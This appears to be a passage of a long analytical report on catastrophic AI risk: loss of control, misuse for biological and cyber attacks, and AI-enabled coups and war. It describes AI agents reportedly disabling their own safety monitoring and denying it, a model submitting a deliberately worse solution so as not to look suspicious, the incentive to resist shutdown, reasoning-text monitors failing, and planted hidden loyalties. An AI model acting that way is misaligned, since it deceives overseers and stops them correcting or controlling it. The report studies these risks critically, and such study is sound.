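The third premise is the one people most often reject on first hearing. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, gave the best-known version of the objection in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to survive and dominate. Evolution gave animals that drive because those without it left fewer descendants. Machines did not evolve this way, so they need not have a drive for self-preservation unless someone builds it in.

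LeCun is right that intelligence doesn't bring a survival instinct with it. The usual reply is that the case for worrying about loss of control doesn't depend on one. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell said of a robot sent to get coffee, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Staying switched on helps the robot finish the errand, whatever it feels, if anything, about being switched off.

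Suppose a robot sent to fetch coffee succeeds 95% of the time if nobody interferes, and there is a 2% chance that someone switches it off on the way. Its overall chance of success is 0.95 × 0.98, or 93.1%. Disabling the switch raises that by 1.9 percentage points, to 95%, so it is the better plan if the robot's objective counts only delivered coffee.

LeCun replied to Russell that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards. The numbers also support this, because the robot's incentive to touch the switch was weak enough for a moderate penalty to remove it. If the designer deducts the equivalent of five percentage points for touching the switch, the plan's value drops to 90% and the robot leaves the switch alone.

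But that penalty covers only the switch, and the machine could still lock the door or talk the owner out of pressing the button. A designer would have to cover every way of avoiding shutdown, including ones that only a more intelligent system might think of. Developers also shape a model's aims through training, with the unreliable results just described, rather than writing them as a formula to which they could add a penalty. LeCun's objection is strong against the claim that any intelligent machine will seek power, but weaker against the claim that some will if their training goes wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly treat power-seeking as dependent on the system and its constraints.

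Two incidents at OpenAI come closest to testing the claim that humans could lose control of AI. On October 20, 2026, the company described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken their safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents pushed too hard to finish their work, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

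Over-persistence would be benign in the sense that it involves no plot, but it is very close to what Russell described, a system that weakens oversight to complete an ordinary task. Neither case shows an AI gathering power over months for a distant purpose. Nobody has observed that, and the least tested part of the argument is whether much more capable systems would do it.

### Whether people would notice in time

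Developers now monitor agents largely by having another AI model read their actions and their reasoning, the step-by-step text a model produces before it acts. Many models write that they are about to take a shortcut, so this method catches a lot of shortcuts, but it works only as long as the text reflects what the model is doing.

Google found out by accident how easily that can change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty for taking shortcuts had mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning during a small training run that did not feed into any product. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the company's safety report. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks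 that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those signs are a fair count of the hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that a reader of the reasoning would miss roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The run is evidence that training can make misbehavior harder to see even when no one intends it to. It is not evidence that the model planned to deceive, since penalizing certain words reduces their use whether or not the model has such a plan.

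AI models have concealed their behavior in ways that look deliberate. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Mythos model, which gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task and then submitted a worse solution than it could have. In its reasoning, the model wrote that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." AISI reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

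The best reason to doubt the fourth premise is that people did notice the misbehavior, and a company that finds such problems while they are small can fix them. This applies to every incident so far. Anthropic caught and published the Mythos case. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its own agents, most of them from May or June.

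OpenAI's list of 19 detected cases is less reassuring than it looks, because it leaves out any that went undetected. The list also can't show how often such cases occur, since OpenAI chose what to publish and the public doesn't know how many agent runs the cases came from.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models supports the premise about unintended aims and shows that the barriers around a test can fail. But OpenAI could still restrict its models afterward, so the attack did not test whether anyone could stop a system that resisted.

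The breach of an Australian Medicare data portal raises more concern about institutions than about AI. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into the portal in June and that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable." The government remained unaware for three months without any AI having to hide the breach. If an agent had been copying itself during that time, the delay could have been decisive. There is no sign that this one was, and the breach is no evidence about AI's long-term aims or whether a loss of control would be permanent.

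The premise also covers whether people can act on what they notice. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's argument, from his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, that an AI resisting control could recruit human allies and exploit disputes between companies, governments and the public. If a government tried to shut the system down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the AI was the problem or the government was abusing its power. The prediction concerns systems with much greater social skill than any incident has revealed. It is plausible mainly because people already disagree about such questions when no AI is involved.

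### Whether people could take control back

The final premise requires a catastrophe from which people can't recover. A cyberattack that shuts down hospitals for a week is terrible, but people can recover from it. The definition that Bengio's group uses also covers cases in which regaining control would be possible but extremely costly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* treats those cases separately. They could kill a great many people, but they don't satisfy the premise.

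A loss of control would probably be permanent, because a system able to take power from people could probably also stop them from taking it back. It could hide copies of itself and act before people had agreed on what was happening. Unlike a human dictator, it also wouldn't have to grow old and die.

Geoffrey Irving has tried to specify what a system would need in order to go further and kill everyone. He was chief scientist of AISI and worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before that. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance of that outcome at about 50%, a number that he offers without claiming precision. His list of the necessary skills, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes, has only four entries:

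- hacking, to take over computers and move between them
- persuasion, to get people to act on the system's behalf
- concealment of its reasoning from people
- planning and coordination among many agents

The list doesn't include robots or weapons. Irving says an AI wouldn't need a body, because it could persuade or deceive people who have one. He adds that the skills on the list are very close to those companies train for on purpose, such as the hacking a good security tester must be able to do or the persuasion a good sales assistant needs. Concealment is the exception because developers don't want it, but Irving says it is increasingly common in the latest models, and Google's accident shows one way it can arise.

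The list makes the first and fourth premises more concrete, because evaluators can test and track each skill. It doesn't establish whether a system would be inclined to use them. Hacking and persuasion might get an AI into a laboratory or a military network, and Irving's skills could plausibly lead to a global catastrophe, but extinction needs a further argument. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that populations are scattered and live in very different circumstances, so that argument has to explain why the survivors of even an unprecedented disaster would all die too.

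One could argue that a superintelligence would have years to kill the remaining survivors, or would make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of its own projects. This is hard to rule out and just as hard to test. The objection that people are too scattered for an AI to kill them all also doesn't apply if people survive but lose power to the AI, which would then only need to keep the power it had taken.

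*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption. For example, if power grids and payment systems stopped working, nobody might be in control. This adds to the ways control could be lost, but such a loss is less likely to be permanent because no opponent would be working to prevent repairs.

### What MIRI and Christiano add

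MIRI holds the most extreme of the prominent positions, expecting superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. It accepts all the premises and considers most of them very likely. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies heavily on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection shaped people only to leave descendants, but people invented contraception. On this view, training will likewise produce systems whose aims match their developers' intentions only until the systems have better options. Developers would also have just one chance, because a failed attempt would leave no one to try again.

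MIRI's claim already assumes that someone builds superintelligence, which leaves four premises. If each has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, there is a 66% chance that all four are true. To be nearly certain of the conclusion, say 95% sure, one would have to be almost 99% sure of each premise. MIRI can reply that the later premises follow almost automatically, because people would have no more chance of containing a superintelligence with the wrong aims than a beginner has of beating a chess engine. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion depend almost entirely on the premise about aims.

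The comparison with evolution is weaker there than MIRI's argument requires. Developers can examine a model during training and correct it, and natural selection had no equivalent step. *Teaching Claude Why* shows that corrections sometimes carry over to situations very different from those in training. MIRI replies that developers see only behavior, and that a model trying to please its graders behaves well while they are looking. Højmark's results make that a serious worry, but they don't make failure nearly certain, since the method was able to detect the problem.

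Christiano is less certain than MIRI about the outcome but more specific about the date. In his first lecture, quoted at length in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He used "takeover" to mean a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge and anyone who tried to stop them, including the American president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon after.

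The subtitle of Wells's article slightly misstates his claim by having him say that AI will probably kill most of us. He told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die. The most likely cause of death can still have a probability well below 50%, because there are many other possible causes. And by his own definition, a takeover could leave people alive.

In the interview with Patel, Christiano put the risk of AI takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers proceed at full speed. Combined with his one-in-three chance of superintelligence in that year, the second estimate implies that he gives a newly built superintelligence a more than 30% chance of taking over, assuming that only a superintelligence could. He expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models.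 But according to Patel's summary, he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and the hope is the one Marks described, that AI systems will solve the problem themselves.

Christiano mainly gives a reason to believe the premise about failing to correct problems in time. If AI goes from moderately useful to superhuman in a few months, there may be no long period of small accidents to learn from. Companies might also recognize the danger and keep going, since their security is too weak to stop a rival from stealing the technology while they wait. His case depends on very fast progress. If the transition takes ten years, much of the urgency disappears, though the problem of unintended aims remains.

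The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February by Bengio's group with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. According to a summary by ASIS, an association of security professionals, the experts differed widely about the future. Some considered loss of control implausible, while others thought it likely enough to take seriously.

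The finding that current systems are too weak to escape control contradicts anyone who reads the Hugging Face or Medicare incidents as the beginning of a takeover. It is consistent with the views of Christiano, MIRI and Irving, who are all talking about systems that don't exist yet. But the finding is becoming outdated. When Bengio's group wrote, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, METR had measured an 80% success rate on tasks that take about three hours. Bengio's group also warned that models were increasingly able to tell a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. That warning applies to the group's own finding, because the evidence for it comes largely from tests.

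## Testing the claim that people could use AI for mass harm

Someone who rejects every premise about loss of control can still worry about misuse, because an AI system needs no aims of its own to help a user kill people. It only has to be capable and do what the user asks. Making models more obedient doesn't reduce this risk and could increase it, so developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block some answers.

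### Nielsen's argument about power

Nielsen argues that the power of superintelligence matters more than whether an AI goes rogue. He starts from the fact that people can use a deep understanding of nature for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to much of modern medicine and materials science, but also to nuclear weapons, and he doubts that people could have had the benefits without the bombs. A superintelligence would speed up science in general, so it would lead to dangerous discoveries as well as useful ones.

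Nielsen then asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin," a cheap technology, easy to make and use, that could kill more than 90% of people. Bostrom named this possibility the vulnerable world hypothesis. Nielsen's candidates include an engineered virus and mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognize. In 2024, many of the scientists pursuing parts of the research on mirror bacteria publicly abandoned it. Work of this kind now takes rare expertise and a lot of money. If AI supplied the expertise, many more people could attempt it, and a few who wanted to could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

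Some people do want to cause mass harm. Nielsen's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists. But the cult also supports the other side of the argument, because knowledge is rarely the only barrier to mass harm. According to a historian whom Nielsen quotes, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens, and its attempts to use biological weapons killed nobody, as far as anyone knows. It had money, laboratories and the will to kill, but it failed at the practical steps.

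Nielsen thinks the strongest objection is that society will respond as it usually does. Governments can control laboratory equipment, companies can screen orders for genetic material, and defenders will have AI too. He agrees that this has worked for thousands of inventions, but doubts that institutions could keep up with a superintelligence. Like Christiano's, his argument therefore depends on fast progress, but it also requires that a recipe for ruin exists and can be found. Nielsen says nobody knows of one yet, so his argument is a good reason to investigate the risk but not a basis for estimating its probability.

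He also rejects the label "misuse," because he thinks it matters little whether a person or a machine holds the power. He concludes that alignment research may backfire by making AI more profitable and so speeding up dangerous capabilities. This seems too strong for the near term, since alignment research includes training models to refuse harmful requests, which currently guards the most capable models against harmful use. But this training only protects models whose owners want it.

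### From intent to an epidemic

A deliberate epidemic would require someone who wants to cause one, knowledge of how to do it, materials, skilled laboratory work and a way to release the result. AI helps most obviously with knowledge. It could also help with laboratory work, by working out why an experiment failed, and with planning at every stage. It can't supply the materials. It might indirectly affect intent, because people who had dismissed an attack as impossible might try one if it looked feasible.

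An invented example shows why the other steps matter. Suppose a group intends to cause mass harm and has a 50% chance of getting the knowledge right, 30% of obtaining the materials, 10% of completing the laboratory work and 20% of releasing the result effectively, with each chance assuming the earlier steps succeeded. Its overall chance is 0.3%. An AI that supplied perfect knowledge would double that to 0.6%, and better answers to factual questions couldn't raise it further. If the AI also doubled the group's chance of completing the laboratory work, the overall chance would reach 1.2%.

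AI agents may be changing the knowledge step faster than chatbots did. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that can run some specialized biological design software on their own. This lets more people use the software and lets experts test far more designs.

### What happens when people try it

Uplift is how much AI improves a person's ability to do something, compared with using other tools. Test scores alone can't measure it, because even when a model outscores experts, a beginner may not know what to ask it or when its answer is wrong. By early 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). To measure uplift, researchers have run trials in which some people work with AI and others without it.

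The largest effect comes from tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave difficult biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

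The blog post *Novice Uplift?* reports that novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to 17% with AI help, so they were still wrong most of the time. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting the best out of them. That gap could close as people get used to the tools.

The advantage from AI largely disappeared in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial run by the nonprofit Active Site in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attempted tasks that model how scientists reconstruct a virus, working with a virus not known to cause disease. Active Site randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models with their safety filters off. Of the 77 people with AI,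 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) with only the internet.

This doesn't show that AI was useless, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The AI group got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, though both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterward, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a slight handicap and a more than twofold benefit, but not the fourfold gain seen on computers.

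Many people concluded that a lack of hands-on skill had held the novices back. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found another cause in the transcripts, bad advice from the AI. In one core task, 12 of the 56 people in the AI group who had apparently chosen suitable materials succeeded (21%). But only 29 of the 56 had used an approach that could work, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%. Those 29 may have been the more able participants. Still, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might well find more uplift.

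Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that inexperience is a weak defense. They write that beginners can learn routine techniques in weeks and that some dangerous work needs mainly those techniques, although diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of practice. They are right that "hands-on skill" covers both easy and difficult things. But more than 90% of Active Site's participants failed after eight weeks in a fully stocked laboratory, so inexperience stopped many people, at least with the AI of 2025.

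In the largest of these studies, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), Amazon recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, using either a search engine or an unreleased AI model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which tool had been used. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant and equal at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revisions of existing ones. Only the radiological plans met that standard, and they no longer did after Amazon added safeguards to the model.

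In the biological part of the study, experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 19% of cases, but the people using it did not produce materially better plans. Impressive output is therefore poor evidence that a model makes people more capable of causing harm. The study has an unavoidable weakness, because nobody carried out the plans and the experts had to guess which would have worked.

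### How much the risk of an epidemic changes

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year, and said it would rise to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. At constant rates, the chance over ten years would be 3% in the first case and 14% in the second.

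The same experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. In a scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate of the annual risk was 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models proprietary and protected them against tricks that get around refusals, and if the law also required companies that make genetic material to screen customers and orders. This drop offsets about nine-tenths of the increase.

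Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, the nonprofit where Jia and her co-authors work, found that o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied an annual risk of 1.5%. But when the institute questioned 77 superforecasters and experts later that year, their median estimate was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader definition of the outbreak. Either the second panel didn't think the test score mattered much, or people are bad at predicting how their own estimates will change.

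Parry, Williams and colleagues describe that second panel in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The panel also predicted the Active Site results. Its median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would finish, about five times the true figure. Virologists were the furthest off, at 40%. After seeing the results, the panel lowered its median estimate of the risk of an outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%. That estimate would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The estimated risk rises by a smaller factor than the novices' success rate, which is reasonable if other barriers remain.

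A global catastrophe would kill about 8,000 times as many people as the 100,000 in the forecast question. The second survey also counted accidental releases, so its 0.3% isn't a forecast of terrorism alone. These forecasts justify spending money on prevention, but they don't show that AI-assisted terrorists are likely to kill a tenth of humanity.

### Mythos and Astra

A cyberattack requires no laboratory, so better AI advice leads to harm more directly. An attacker has to find a software flaw and then build an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to break in.

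On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. It gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes how the model found and exploited zero-days, flaws unknown to software makers, in every major operating system and web browser. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

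Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used public evidence to test critics' suspicion that these capabilities had been exaggerated. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

Anthropic was right about half of its claim, but it is less clear whether Mythos was also much better at finding flaws. Publicly recorded serious flaws at 21 notable organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

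OpenAI reached a similar point four months later. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), it said it could no longer rule out that its unreleased Astra model had "critical" cyber capability. A model meets that definition if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules.

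By September 1, OpenAI had removed the doubt by announcing in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was the first to meet the definition. In expert-led tests, it had broken out of a hardened browser and taken full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI delayed the release and limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it, up from 59% for the previous model. That is a large improvement, but if every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker would have even odds of succeeding within eight attempts. In practice the attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI also needs its other filters and its ability to close accounts.

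### What decides whether attackers or defenders gain

A tool that finds software flaws helps whoever runs it first, whether attackers or defenders, which is a strong argument for giving defenders a head start. If the software's maker finds a flaw first, it can release a fix that removes the flaw once users install it. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in Project Glasswing, said that AI models did a year's worth of its security testing in under three weeks.

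But publishing a fix also reveals to attackers that a flaw exists, and they can exploit it wherever the fix hasn't been installed. Suppose a hospital takes 40 days to install a fix. If attackers need 30 days to build an exploit, the hospital is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts their work to one day, it is exposed for 39. Better exploit-building, where Mythos clearly stood out, therefore favors attackers when defenders are slow. Epoch AI concluded that if such models became widely available, much faster fixes would be needed to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

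Access also matters, and IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Project Glasswing as limited to a few major technology companies. A water utility running 15-year-old equipment benefits only if its supplier still issues fixes and someone installs them. In the long run defenders may have an advantage, because a program contains a limited number of flaws and its maker can search for them before release. The curl result is consistent with this, though Epoch AI attributes it to earlier AI tools having already found most of the flaws.

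Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks, because developers can send out software updates remotely, while a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. A cyberattack kills large numbers of people only if it disables something they depend on, such as hospitals or water, for longer than they can cope. The evidence that AI helps with hacking is much stronger than the evidence that it helps with biological attacks, but the hacking evidence mainly supports a fear of costly disruption, and forecasts of cybercrime usually estimate financial losses.

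### Why open-weight models set a deadline

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download and run a copy. The developer can't monitor or recall those copies, and users can retrain them. Nielsen cites a 2023 experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open model, making it far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic pathogen.

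The safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI therefore protect the public only until open models become equally capable. If open models trailed the best closed ones by nine months, then by January 2027 anyone could download a model with the abilities that Anthropic restricted in April 2026, without the safeguards. Theft of a closed model's weights would shorten the delay. The restrictions are still worth having, because nine months is enough time to fix a great deal of software, but their value depends on people using the time to make those fixes.

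This also weakens the more hopeful half of the biological forecast. The drop from 1.25% to 0.4% was forecast on the assumption that the leading models stay proprietary, which no single company can guarantee. Screening orders for genetic material would keep working after open models caught up, because it doesn't depend on which model a customer used, and so would other defenses outside the AI companies, such as cleaner indoor air.

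Open models let independent researchers and small organizations do defensive work without a large company's permission. The startup AISLE says that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos. Recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code, but if AISLE is right, open models already have part of the capability that defenders need to prepare for.

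### A checklist for alarming claims

Four questions help in judging a claim that an AI system has become dangerous in the wrong hands:

- Uplift over what? The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a trial in which 20 people planned how to reconstruct a virus with either Reflection's Beam model or an existing rival, Kimi K3. Average scores were 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi, a difference that was not statistically significant, and the company concluded that neither model gave novices material help. Comparing two models with each other can't establish that. A series of models, each only slightly more helpful than the last, can also add up to a large change from having no AI.
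- For whom? Most trials study novices, who may be the least dangerous users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that organized groups can turn better information into action by pooling skills, and that insiders can get around checks that would stop an outsider. The five worrying biology cases that Anthropic published in September all involved scientists, according to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*.
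- Measured how? A trial should include similar people working without AI, as in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, where half of the 157 participants attempted hacking challenges that way. It is also worth asking for the success rates behind any multiple, and for the age of the models.
- Which barriers remain? A test may have removed some of them in advance. Active Site supplied all the laboratory materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's review, switches off standard security protections, so a high score there is weak evidence about a well-defended bank.

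## Testing the claim that AI could bring seized power or great-power war

Some of the people best placed to misuse AI already run governments, armies and AI companies. A terrorist has to get around a model's safeguards, but a president or chief executive might simply order engineers to remove them. The AI would then do what that leader wanted, whatever the effect on everyone else. People also fear conflict between countries, because a government that expects AI to make its rival unbeatable may act before that happens.

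### Why rulers have needed other people

In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, as chancellor. Civil servants refused to carry out his orders and workers across Germany went on strike. Kapp could not run the country, and he gave up within five days.

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), written for the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI could do these people's jobs, using robots for the physical work, someone attempting a coup like Kapp's wouldn't need them. The argument concerns AI well beyond today's systems, able to beat top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking.

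A head of state could seize power fairly openly, by insisting that military and government AI put the leader's orders above the law. Armies would be cautious about adopting fully autonomous weapons, but fear of falling behind could rush them into it.

The head of an AI company would have to work in secret. Davidson and colleagues imagine a chief executive who tells the company's AI research systems to build models that seem to respect the law but secretly serve the chief executive. Those models design the next generation and pass on the hidden loyalty, until an army buys a system that has it. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their real goal until they can act on it, but these fall far short of showing that a hidden loyalty could survive several generations of models and an army's own tests.

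Exclusive access to the best AI could also be enough to seize power. By 2030, the largest AI company may have computers that perform about 10^23 operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17, so if AI became as efficient as a brain, the company could run between a million (10^23 ÷ 10^17) and ten billion copies. A few executives could have these copies develop weapons or hack military robots, without employing anyone who might report them to the police.

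### What a seizure of power would take

In the interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), Davidson described three ways AI could be used to seize power. In the first, a military coup, the plotters take over an army that already relies on AI. In the second, a private group builds its own AI-controlled force. In the third, an elected leader uses AI to dismantle the checks on their power.

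Seizing power with a private army is the hardest route, because it needs a huge technical lead and factories that nobody inspects. A military coup has to wait until armed forces have handed a lot of fighting to machines. An elected leader needs much less, because AI that does surveillance, censorship and propaganda runs on office computers and could be introduced one department at a time. This route could therefore open years before the others.

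All three routes also require a leader who wants that much power, and Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how common such leaders are. The AI must be loyal too, because plotters who misjudged it might win and then lose power to it. Alignment research therefore reduces the risk of AI takeover but also makes AI more dependable for people trying to seize power. This is one reason why *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate problem from takeover by AI.

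Rival developers are one of several obstacles to anyone trying to seize power with AI. A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) estimates that around five companies are in the race, though there could be as few as two or as many as a dozen. If several of them have similar AI, no single chief executive has a monopoly on it. That protection disappears if one company automates its research and pulls far ahead, or if a government merges the projects into one.

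Leaks are another obstacle to secretly changing a model's loyalties. Today that would involve engineers who could speak out, and Coxon and Marks showed in September that people at AI companies will say alarming things in public. But if a company needed fewer engineers, it would also have fewer potential whistleblowers.

Courts can rule against a leader, but their rulings take effect only when officials and police carry them out. Davidson and colleagues therefore want government AI to follow the law whoever gives the orders. They also want armies to buy AI from several suppliers, and they don't want any one person to command enough of it to stage a coup.

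Physical limits offer only limited protection against a seizure of power. Robots need factories, fuel and repairs, so building an army from nothing is slow. But past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

These obstacles are considerable now, but most will weaken as institutions hand work to AI. A coup by superhuman AI is unlikely next year. The more immediate question for legislators is whose orders the government's AI follows, which is much easier to settle before the systems are in place. Davidson and colleagues think countermeasures could make the risk very low, though they admit a powerful leader could remove many of them.

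### How fear of a rival could start a war

A group that took over the country with the best AI might then dominate other countries. A lead large enough for that is called a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that AI could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. (Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety.) In a later essay, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could keep developing new weapons faster than anyone else could respond.

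Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that any state could get so far ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a few months could be enough once AI does all the research. If the leader is six months ahead and automation makes its research ten times faster, it will have made five years of progress at the old pace by the time the rival reaches the same point. Whether research would speed up that much is the unsettled question about an intelligence explosion. Even if it did, spies could steal the results, and the leader would still have to manufacture any new weapons.

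A country can fear such an advantage without proof of it. When a state builds missiles only for defense, its neighbor can't be sure of that and builds more of its own, which leaves both less safe. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. AI makes it worse because satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether it is using a data center to design medicines or cyberweapons.

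Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see three dangers in a race between the United States and China. The first is losing, since at most one side can win and it may not be the side that started the race.

The second danger is great-power war. Racing states might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons to save time in a crisis. The Soviet "dead hand" system for automating a launch is a precedent. Each side might also misjudge the other's strength, or discover too late that hackers had disabled its defenses. A state that expected to fall permanently behind might attack while it still could.

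The political scientist Karl Mueller takes up that last possibility in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers. He argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for peace than its actual capabilities. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival's project will let the rival dominate it. It believes a strike would end the project but carry a 10% chance of nuclear war, which it considers twice as bad as domination. If domination counts as a harm of 1, the expected harm is 0.3 from waiting and 0.2 from striking, so the government strikes. If the real chance of domination was 1%, it has risked nuclear war because of a mistaken estimate. But if it thinks the strike has only a 50% chance of ending the project, the expected harm from striking rises to about 0.34 and waiting looks better.

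There are good reasons to doubt that such an attack will happen soon. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centers over apparently harmless research would be extraordinarily reckless. Mueller adds that China might prefer to let American companies go first and then copy them. The risk would rise sharply if one side could see that the other's AI had begun improving itself, or during a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

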